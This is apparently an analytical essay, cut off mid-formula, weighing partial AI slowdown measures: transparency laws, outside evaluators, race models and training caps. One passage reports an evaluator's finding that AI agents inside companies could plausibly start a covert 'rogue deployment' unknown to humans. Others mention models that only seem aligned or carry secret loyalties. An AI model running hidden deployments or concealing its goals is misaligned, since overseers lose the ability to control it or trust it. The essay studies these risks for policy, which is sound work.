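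A little algebra makes the point general. Let r be the chance of disaster without the measure. Suppose the measure prevents a fraction a of the disasters that would otherwise have happened, and causes one in a fraction h of the cases that would otherwise have ended well. It reduces the total risk if

a·r > h·(1 − r).

A badly flawed measure with an h of 20% only has to prevent about 0.2% of disasters to be worthwhile if r is 99%. If r is 80%, it has to prevent 5%. If r is 10%, it would have to prevent 180%, which is impossible.

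Pessimism alone doesn't justify supporting every measure. If disaster is 99% likely because alignment is almost impossible with current methods, most measures would prevent hardly any disasters, so *a* would be tiny. Each measure would still take money and political attention from something that might work better.

Davidson's point also limits Scher and colleagues' argument that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. A halt that works could remove most of that risk, so the argument for it is strong. The argument is weaker for part of a halt, because someone who puts the risk at 10% has much more to lose from a flawed measure than someone who puts it at 99%.

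### Parts as steps towards the whole plan

So far the comparison has assumed that a part stays a part. Governments might also complete the plan later, and adopting one part could make that more or less likely. Let p₁ be the chance that they complete it if they adopt the part now, and p₀ the chance if they don't. The part is worth adopting if

p₁·V(full) + (1 − p₁)·V(part) > p₀·V(full) + (1 − p₀)·V(none).

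With the estimates of 95 for the full plan and 20 for none, and an illustrative p₀ of 10%, the right-hand side is 9.5 + 18 = 27.5. Suppose a part is worth 15 alone, slightly worse than nothing. The left-hand side is then 15 + 80p₁, so adopting the part still beats doing nothing if it raises the chance of completion above about 16%. If the part is worth 25 alone, the left-hand side is 25 + 70p₁, and adopting it is a mistake if it cuts the chance of completion below about 4%, even though it is useful by itself.

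Solving for p₁ gives the size of the change that is needed:

p₁ − p₀ > (1 − p₀) · [V(none) − V(part)] / [V(full) − V(part)].

The right side is the harm divided by the gap between the part and the full plan. That gap is large here, so a part that loses five points needs to raise the chance of completion by only 5.6 percentage points. The crude slowdown, at 50, beats 27.5 even if it removes any chance of completing the plan. Anyone who accepts these numbers should support the crude slowdown, whatever they believe about its political effects.

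The result depends on the starting odds. Hamamoto reports that the authors give Plan A 3 to 15%, and Kokotajlo's range of 5 to 20% also covers something like Plan A.

| Chance of completion without the part (p₀) | Part worth 15 alone pays if p₁ exceeds | Part worth 25 alone pays if p₁ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | pays at any p₁ |
| 10% | 16% | 4% |
| 15% | 20% | 9% |
| 20% | 25% | 14% |

Adopting a part that helps on its own risks little if the full plan has almost no chance. But if the plan has a fair chance, protecting that chance matters more than a small immediate gain.

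The authors' odds aren't exactly p₀, because they already allow for the possibility that governments begin with a part. Suppose there is an even chance that governments adopt a registry, and the full plan has a 16% chance if they do and a 4% chance if they don't. The overall odds are then 10%, but the correct p₀ for judging the registry is 4%. Using 10% would make the registry look like a worse bet than it is.

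The less the complete plan is worth, the more a harmful part must raise the chance of completing it to be justified. With Lifland's figures of 42 for Plan A and 10 for the race, and the same p₀ of 10%, a part that is five points worse than the race would have to raise that chance to about 22% instead of 16%.

Greenblatt is optimistic about such steps, and says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that badly done versions of the plan "can bootstrap into better ones". A first agreement could give inspectors experience and give each government evidence that the other keeps its word. But it could also lead voters to think the problem is solved, or provoke companies into organising against further rules. The best available evidence on which effect is stronger is what happened after earlier partial treaties, though it won't give an exact p₁.

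The formula also assumes that the complete plan is worth the same however governments reach it. That may be false if the first part does lasting damage. A government that published dangerous algorithms could not take them back when it later signed a treaty, so the treaty would be worth less than 95. Delay could also reduce the plan's value, since completing it in 2032 would be no use if superintelligence arrived in 2030.

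### Whether only a full halt is worth having

Some of the people who fear superintelligence most would reject many of these parts. When a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that this was far too short. He argued that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take 30 years or more, and that a fatal first attempt would leave nobody to learn from it. Scher and colleagues call preventing superintelligence until people can mitigate its catastrophic risks "the only acceptable solution".

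If safety needs 30 years, a five-year pause may only postpone the disaster. In the formula, V(part) is then about equal to V(none), and the condition reduces to p₁ > p₀. A part has no value of its own, but it is still worth adopting if it makes a full halt more likely. Someone who thinks only a full halt would prevent disaster can therefore still support partial steps, and Scher and colleagues do propose to build up to their treaty in stages. A supporter of a full halt should oppose a small first step only if it would make the full halt less likely, for example by giving politicians an excuse to stop there.

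Anyone who thinks short pauses achieve nothing must also be confident about how long the work will take. If the time needed were equally likely to be anything between zero and 30 years, a five-year pause would have a one-in-six chance of being enough. Scher and colleagues grant that a five-year pause might help, but they want preparations for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

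The value of a year of delay depends partly on who does the research. Kokotajlo said on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, as capable as human researchers and thinking a hundred times faster, could finish the research in a few years. Scher and colleagues doubt that AIs could do this safely, because early ones may be too weak to solve the problem and any strong enough may already be beyond control. If they are right, Plan A's controlled progress adds danger without adding much safety, whereas if Kokotajlo is right, a full halt prevents people from building the AIs that could help them most.

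According to Hamamoto, Plan A says that a halt (Plan S) might be better than its own proposal and would be harder for inexpert regulators to get wrong. It still favors its own proposal, predicting that a shutdown deal would collapse within about a decade and that less safety research would be done in the meantime. A colleague of the Plan A team estimates a 50% chance of serious trouble within ten years. If that risk stayed the same each decade, an agreement would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years without such trouble. A halt might become more stable as people grew used to it, but its supporters need some reason to expect that.

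Even the strongest supporters of a halt sometimes see value in other plans. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he thinks people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. For Soares, V(full) is the value of a halt, and Plan A is the part that might lead to one.

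### Whether slowing down costs too much

Other critics think that even a good slowdown would do more harm than good. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* distinguishes two kinds of objection to *AI 2040: Plan A*. One is that the plan would fail to achieve its goals. The other is that it would destroy things the critic cares about, which an estimate of takeover risk does not include. Someone who values free research or privacy for its own sake has to subtract that loss from V(full) and V(part) before making any comparison.

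Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes both kinds of objection. He thinks societies do best by trial and error, except with a narrow set of risks such as biological weapons, and that no one can plan an entire economy around a technology nobody understands yet. He also fears the inspection system would give governments tools for repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the plan allows ten more years of trial and error than a race would. It adds that the American president can already take control of an AI company under emergency laws, and that opening research to the public would spread power more widely.

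The first answer is convincing if the alternative is an intelligence explosion that lasts a year. If progress will be gradual anyway, companies and regulators will have the ten years even without a treaty. The second answer shows that governments already have great power over AI, but a permanent inspection system could still make that power easier to use. The second answer also depends on the plan being complete, because a government that adopted the inspections but left out the public research would get more control without the openness meant to restrain it.

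Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, asks what researchers could have learned by pausing in 2023 that would have made Mythos, a powerful 2026 model from Anthropic, safer. He argues that alignment has progressed alongside capability, and that companies have a commercial reason to continue that progress because customers want AI they can control. Thomas Larsen, Plan A's lead author, replies that the plan would pause only once AI reached the level of the best human experts. That answers the objection for Plan A, but not for a low training cap, which would stop developers before they had systems that capable to study.

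The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam considers Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism, but favours more transparency and independent audits of AI companies. So a person can reject the full plan and still want part of it. For that person, the completion formula gives a part less value the more it raises the chance of the full plan. Suppose that someone values the full plan at 10, doing nothing at 80 and audits alone at 85, and gives the full plan a 2% chance without audits. Audits are then worth having only if the full plan's chance with them is below about 8.5%. Supporters who promote a measure as the first step towards a treaty may lose the votes of people who would have accepted it by itself.

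Much of this dispute is about what would happen without a slowdown. Naam says he would change his mind if there were evidence of a fast takeoff, together with a risk of losing control and AI that might turn against people. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that anyone who objects mainly because such risks seem unlikely should ask whether they would support restraint if they changed their mind about the risks. Their answer would show whether they disagree with Plan A about the danger, or about the remedy or its downsides.

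Someone who is unsure whether superintelligence is near can weigh the gain G from a measure if it is near against the harm C from the measure if it isn't. If s is the chance that superintelligence is near, the measure is worthwhile when s·G > (1 − s)·C, or s > C/(G + C). If G is 30 points, the difference between the crude slowdown and none, s must be above 9% when C is 3 points and above 25% when C is 10 points. Mowshowitz does not find it obvious that a modest probability is enough, because a plan this disruptive would do real damage if superintelligence were not coming.

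Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, does not know which of these worlds he lives in, so he proposes that the two sides agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic. They would also agree to be much more open to a slowdown if enough of these signs appeared within a set time. Both sides could accept the deal because sceptics expect the signs not to appear and people who fear AI expect that they will. Such a part would sacrifice little in a world without superintelligence and would raise the chance of completing the plan in a world with it. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone could make the agreement binding, since AI developers have already passed several points that people once regarded as clear warnings.

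## Transparency without enforcement

Companies and governments have begun to adopt transparency without most of the other parts of a slowdown plan. To be transparent, a company can publish its safety policies and report incidents, let outside evaluators examine its models and records, or make its research public, as Plan A proposes. Outsiders may learn from any of these that a company is doing something dangerous, but making it stop takes enforcement, and a government that can require openness may not have that power.

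### Publishing safety policies and incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. But because each company writes its own framework, a company that promises little can legally continue a dangerous project.

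Such a law reduces risk only if customers, investors, employees or voters react to what companies publish, or if companies change their behaviour because they expect a reaction. People do not always react well to disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins after a brief look. Advisers who could examine the jar more closely made suggestions, and some earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers did not know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them with worse guesses and less money. Cain and colleagues think some advisers felt free to exaggerate once the other person had been warned, while others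 inflated their advice because they expected people to discount it.

An AI company that assesses the dangers of its own products has a similar conflict of interest, and publishing a warning might make its managers feel freer to go ahead. The comparison is loose, because those advisers could not avoid their conflict. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them refused when they had to disclose it.

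Disclosure can work well when companies are able to fix what they would be embarrassed to disclose. A 1996 American law required water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations, and required the larger suppliers to mail it to every customer. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). They found that the mailing requirement cut total violations by 30 to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

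Those suppliers already had to meet legal limits on contaminants, so customers knew what counted as a violation and regulators had grounds to act. No law limits how capable an AI model may be or how quickly a company may automate its research. If a company reported that AI had doubled the pace of its research, readers would learn something important, but they could not point to a rule it had broken.

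### Access for outside evaluators

Readers have more reason to trust a company's report if an outsider has checked it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI that automates research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought Anthropic's survey of how its staff used AI models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. The report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

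Evaluators gained more access that spring. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human knowing.

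One of METR's evaluators describes the limits of this access on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The team had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people cannot read, but it could not ask for a detailed description of how the company trained its models. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence among themselves. When the team could finally talk to other experts, those experts raised many considerations it had missed.

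In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing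 it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore had to trust METR for much of the reasoning behind its conclusions.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. At the end of the month, it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. METR's findings may have influenced these decisions, but the order of events does not prove it, and Anthropic gave its own reasons for both. METR had no power to require either step, so a company less willing to act could have received the same findings and changed nothing.

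A bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank. The closest equivalent to that authority for AI is the European Commission. Since August 2026, it has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in Europe. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

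This gives the EU a way to act on what evaluators find, but only if a company has failed to meet one of the Act's duties. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers, but it doesn't limit how capable a model may become. It also exempts research and testing that companies do before putting a model on the market. Much of the danger in an intelligence explosion would come from models that companies use internally, and it is uncertain how far the Act covers those.

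### Making research public

Under Plan A's total research transparency, anyone could rent computing power in the data centres where companies develop AI, run experiments on half-trained models and read almost all the code, so outsiders would not depend on a few evaluators. The model weights and some of the training data would stay sealed. Only about one megabyte per second could leave the data centre, and people would bid for shares of that capacity. Even a thief who won every auction would need about 12 days to extract a terabyte, roughly the size of a large model. All outgoing data would also go into a public archive, where others might notice the theft.

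Plan A's authors expect many benefits from this, but several of them depend on other parts of the plan.

| Expected benefit | How openness would bring it about | What remains without limits on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Better rules | Independent scientists check companies' safety claims | Little, unless someone has the power to make and enforce rules |
| More safety research | Many more researchers can test the newest models | Most of it, though they may have less time |
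| No secret loyalties (models trained to serve someone covertly) | Training records expose the attempt | Most of it, if the records are complete |
| Less concentrated power | Competitors copy the leader's methods | Some, but more companies can join the race |
| Less reward for racing | A better algorithm no longer gives a lasting lead | Some, but companies can still race to buy chips |
| Easier checks on agreements | Outsiders can spot violations | None, until there is an agreement to check |

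The authors recommend total research transparency mainly because they think it would lead to better rules. Without it, regulators would depend on experts at the companies they regulate, and the authors think the resulting poor regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. This argument holds only if there is regulation. If governments required openness but could not restrict what they found, the strongest reason for publishing the research would be gone, while most of the drawbacks would remain.

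Even the complete plan doesn't specify how governments would turn what they learn about each other's AI research into rules. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on a model that keeps learning after its release. American regulators think this is dangerous and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban, provided that America adopts it too. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure, and that neither country would accept so much exposure without one. Kokotajlo replies that openness and the threat to destroy each other's compute would still be better than the present situation, even if governments had to settle each case as it came up. But his reply relies partly on that threat, and with openness alone, the American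 president would know about the Chinese research but have less to bargain with.

The effect on racing is more mixed. Many researchers think it helps safety that current models write out their reasoning in words people can read, yet each company has a reason to explore methods that would end this, in case a competitor does so first. If all research were public, no company would need to fear a secret breakthrough, and a company that made a breakthrough could not keep the advantage. Plan A treats this as a second line of defence, because it also limits algorithmic progress directly. Without those limits, the field might advance faster because every company could build on the others' discoveries, even though each would have less reason to invest. The company with the most chips could also gain the most from a shared discovery.

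Openness also reduces the reward for safety research. Suppose a safety method costs $30 million to develop, saves each company that uses it $10 million in accidents, and would bring its inventor another $40 million in customers if competitors did not have it. An inventor that keeps the method secret gains $50 million, which more than covers the cost. If the method is public, the inventor gains only $10 million and has no commercial reason to develop it, even though five companies using it would save $50 million in total. This is the free-rider problem, in which each company waits for another to pay.

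Plan A proposes large government subsidies for alignment research. Another idea is to give the inventors of safety methods temporary patents that would let them release more capable models than their competitors. The subsidies could work without a slowdown, but the patents would be worthless unless regulators were already limiting which models companies could release. Plan A also warns of "safety theatre". A company that has to publish everything may avoid experiments that could show its models misbehaving.

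Publishing research also gives away something that a government could have exchanged for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact enforces itself because each side loses something by leaving. If the leader had already published those discoveries, it would have to find something else to offer.

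### What would leak, and to whom

Openness would also help people who wanted to develop AI in secret. Plan A compares three regimes, and two of them restrict what leaves a guarded site. Filtered transparency keeps researchers and auditors inside, lets the researchers go home from time to time, and releases redacted reports. Algorithmic security keeps both groups inside for long periods and releases almost nothing. The last column of the table below gives one author's estimate of how much of the information that matters for safety decisions would reach the wider world.

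| Regime | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress that covert projects could use | Safety information available outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from more training compute, whose results are stored in the weights. Under total research transparency, for instance, the total is about 38%, the average of 67% and 10%. The authors call the estimates for algorithms very rough and would like security experts to make their own.

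The harm from the leaks would depend on how much compute the covert project had. A member of the Plan A team estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, and another author thinks an American one could divert a similar share. The team has published estimates of two different risks from such projects. Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 10% that one would match top human experts before 2040 without being caught. Another author puts the chance at around 20% that a covert project, whether or not it stayed hidden, would overtake the countries keeping the deal or come close enough to force them to respond.

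All these figures assume that governments have counted the chips and are watching the data centres. If they adopted public research alone, a competitor could openly use the published algorithms on every chip it owned, instead of secretly on 0.5% of the world's supply. American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a guess in the critical essay on Plan A. If that lead came entirely from algorithms, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, publishing the algorithms would help Chinese developers as much as doubling their compute. This might reduce the danger that one country dominates the other, but it would also give a country that wanted to slow down less time to spare.

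### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Published research would also show competitors how far ahead or behind they were. Lawson has argued that more knowledge does not necessarily improve decisions. The race for the atomic bomb is an example. American scientists knew that Germany might build a bomb but not how little progress it had made. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. He might also have done nothing if he had never suspected that they were trying to build one.

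*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how such knowledge affects a race to develop powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

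Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all the teams choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s·e more than letting a rival win. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s·e/µ = 1/n, which gives

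s = µ/(e·n), or 1 if that is smaller.

If each team knows only its own capability x, the same reasoning gives s = x/(e·n − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the largest risks, but the most capable team always wins, so the winner takes large risks only when all the teams are weak.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap Δ between the two best teams. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected value would then be about s − Δ. By staying behind, it gets (1 − e)·s. The leader can be only as careful as it can afford to be without tempting the second team to overtake, so

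s − Δ = (1 − e)·s, which gives s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk for two teams:

| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
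| Lower enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but this is only partly true of disclosure between rivals. Companies already know a good deal about their own abilities, so disclosure moves them from the middle column to the last one. That change raises the risk by 9 percentage points in the first row and lowers it by 11 in the second. When everyone's capability is public, the risk in the first row also rises with the number of teams, from 42% with two to 67% with five. This is a concern for Plan A, in which publishing research is meant to bring more companies to the frontier.

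Capability is fixed in the model, but publishing research would help the weaker team catch up. If that narrowed the capability gap from 0.4 to 0.1 while enmity stayed at 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. But sharing research might also make losing less bad, because the winner could not keep its methods to itself. If enmity fell from 0.8 to 0.2 too, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Openness therefore makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap.

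Emery-Xu and colleagues change the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model there are two countries, and the chance that country i wins is

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, k is capability minus safety, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners buys only a small advantage, so countries that know they are close still have reason to be careful. Disclosure also lets a country that is far behind see that racing is hopeless.

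Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, private information becomes safer once decisiveness, m, rises above about 6. They suggest that m tends to be higher when participants are confident about how to make progress and expect it soon. AI may therefore be moving into the range where disclosure is dangerous, because better algorithms and more compute have improved models predictably for years, and AI is now speeding up AI research.

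Historical cases illustrate the model. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Americans learned that they were close behind, hurried their own programme and launched a satellite four months later. By contrast, most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and have not tried to catch up. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they do not test it, because the countries without nuclear weapons also had treaties, alliances and the threat of retaliation to consider.

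### Can rivals stop without an enforcer?

In these models each team chooses its level of safety once. Real companies can watch one another and respond, which may let them restrain themselves without a government. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance a technology until they decide to stop. Further progress brings profit but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once that risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other will. If each firm is rational, knows that the other is too, and sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances the technology past a definite limit. A firm that stops first knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue.

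This is the best theoretical case for transparency without enforcement, but the model implicitly commits firms to stopping, because a firm that stops can never restart. An AI company that announced a pause could resume the next month, so its rival would have less reason to stop too.

Slow detection can make racing forever an equilibrium, because a firm that stops may fall too far behind before its rival finds out and follows. But faster detection does not always help if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, firms that take more than about 2.3 years on average to detect a stop can agree to stop together at a fixed moment. If detection takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, no such agreement holds and the race continues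 until disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping becomes possible again.

This happens because faster detection makes waiting less risky. When news is slow, a firm that holds out for proof of the other's good faith risks disaster for a long time. When news arrives sooner, that risk is smaller, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. Going first becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still. The exact figures mean little outside the model, but they are a clear example of how a modest improvement in monitoring can make cooperation impossible even when a large one would make it work.

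### Security that hides progress

Instead of opening up research, a government could tighten security at its AI companies without letting a rival's auditors in. This would make theft harder and slow the spread of dangerous methods, but it would also leave a rival less able to tell whether the companies had slowed down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this problem in a second model, where firms can restart after a pause. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing, where the firms stay at a safe pace together, is not. If the danger is moderate, both can be equilibria, and if it is high, only pacing can be. In these last two cases, firms that care only about their own profits can keep to a safe pace without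 a regulator. Secrecy weakens this restraint, because a firm that can hide its internal progress for some time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an informal understanding more tempting.

Rivals that lack information about each other may also assume the worst. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American Air Force officers estimated that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961, when the Americans discovered the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Khrushchev had hoped his claims would persuade the Americans to give way, but the Americans could not check the claims and built up their own forces instead.

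Secrecy can also prevent a race. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without prompting its rivals to start programmes of their own, because other countries did not realise how far it had got. AI companies, by contrast, sell their models to the public and compete openly for chips and staff, so their rivals already know there is a race and are uncertain mainly about its pace.

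To judge whether a company has slowed down, rivals need to know how capable its internal models are and how quickly they are improving, but not how to build them. METR's November assessment came close to this kind of disclosure, since it estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving while Anthropic withheld evidence that might have helped competitors. A Chinese official reading it would still have to trust an American nonprofit and accept the redactions. Publishing the pace of improvement would help two governments that distrust each other only if each could check the other's figures.

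## Limits on AI training adopted alone

A limit on training slows AI directly, so it doesn't depend on how investors or voters react to what companies disclose. But governments could easily adopt an incomplete one. If regulators can't tell safety research from other AI research, they may cap all of it, which could delay AI for years but leave little safety work done in that time. They may also restrict companies' software but let them keep buying chips, which could lead to a faster intelligence explosion than the one the limit postponed.

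### What a year of delay is worth

People tend to describe a slowdown by its length. Axios' *First look* (2026), a news report on the release of Plan A, quotes Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". One of his coauthors argues that length is a poor measure, and that five years used well could reduce the risk of an AI takeover far more than ten used badly.

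This is partly because the coauthor guesses that avoiding the worst outcomes could take hundreds or thousands of years of research progress at human speed. Ten extra years of human work would barely help, and a low training cap would rule out the capable AIs that might do the rest.

A blunt cap slows safety experiments too. Suppose superintelligence is two years away, and each year safety researchers do four units of work that needs only thought and six that needs a lot of compute. A cap then cuts everyone's compute so much that all research depending on it runs at a fifth of the speed, and superintelligence takes ten years instead of two.

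| | Years until superintelligence | Safety work needing only thought | Safety work needing compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Cap on all research | 10 | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Cap that exempts safety research | 10 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Under the blunt cap, experiments take five times as long but have five times as long to run, so the same number get done and the whole gain comes from the extra time to think. With these invented numbers the gain is still large, which fits the coauthor's guess that a crude slowdown would raise the chance of a great future from 20% to 50%. But if nine of the ten units needed compute, the blunt cap would raise the total only from 20 to 28, while the cap with an exemption would still raise it to 100.

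An exemption for safety research requires regulators who can recognise it, which is difficult because the same experiment often improves both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it easier to control and a better product. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it might take an expert to see that something presented as alignment research was making an AI much more capable. A government without such experts has to choose between a cap that also restricts safety research and an exemption that companies can abuse.

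Safety researchers also need to study the right kind of system. The coauthor imagines a long slowdown before 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety researchers would have spent those years studying older designs, and much of what they learned would have been useless afterwards. For the same reason, a cap that stops AI well below human level may come too early. One proposal for designing slowdowns better recommends moving slowly through the range of abilities where safety work is most productive, rather than stopping before it.

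Scher and colleagues would deliberately stop earlier. According to Kokotajlo, people at MIRI expect officials to approve AIs that only seem aligned, even before AI matches the best human experts. If that expectation is right, the systems most worth studying are too dangerous to build, and it is better to study weaker ones even if the results are less relevant.

### When the safer method needs more compute

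A good slowdown also lets developers use methods that are safer but less efficient. The lost efficiency is called a safety tax. For example, developers can keep models' reasoning readable when "neuralese", reasoning in long strings of numbers, would be more efficient. A rule that binds every company lets each use safer methods without losing customers to a competitor that doesn't.

Kokotajlo gives the example of a safe method that needs ten times as much compute. If the stock of chips is growing tenfold every year or two, companies can use the method and soon make up for the extra compute it needs. With a fixed amount of compute, they would have to accept much slower progress.

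A cap on training operations makes the problem worse because it gives companies at the limit a strong reason to use the most efficient method available, whether or not it is safe. Under the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations, a developer whose safer method needed ten times as many operations would end up with a model no better than an efficient one trained with 10²³, and couldn't make up the difference by spending more. A ceiling on capability would let a company spend ten times as much to reach the permitted level safely, and greater efficiency would only lower its costs.

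A cap could do harm by itself in this way, but that doesn't show that a cap is worse than a race. Racing companies also fall behind if they accept a tenfold penalty. The cap adds to the pressure only to the extent that, without it, they could have bought enough chips to make up the difference. The draft agreement tries to remove the pressure by restricting training techniques and banning research into more efficient ones, but a government that passed only the cap would leave the pressure in place.

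Regulators could also limit a company's total research compute, rather than the size of its largest training run. One version combines a hard cap on research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and keeps a limit on single runs as a backstop. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of open questions from the AI Futures Project, gives a central estimate that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. At the central estimate, a one-year explosion would take six years. Another question on the list is how much progress in algorithms would slow if companies could not run very large experiments. The answer determines how quickly better algorithms would undermine a cap on training runs.

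### Chips that build up behind a limit on software

Plan A slows AI mainly by limiting algorithms, while companies keep building data centres. According to a supplement to the plan, the world's AI compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, and by a factor of about 1.3 to 2 a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson calculates what would happen if the limit failed after the chips had accumulated.

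From the start of 2030 to the start of 2033, compute grows by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold. From then until 2040 it grows by another 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.9, roughly 100-fold again. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. More generally, if a tenfold increase makes it b times faster, an N-fold increase makes it

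b^(log₁₀ N)

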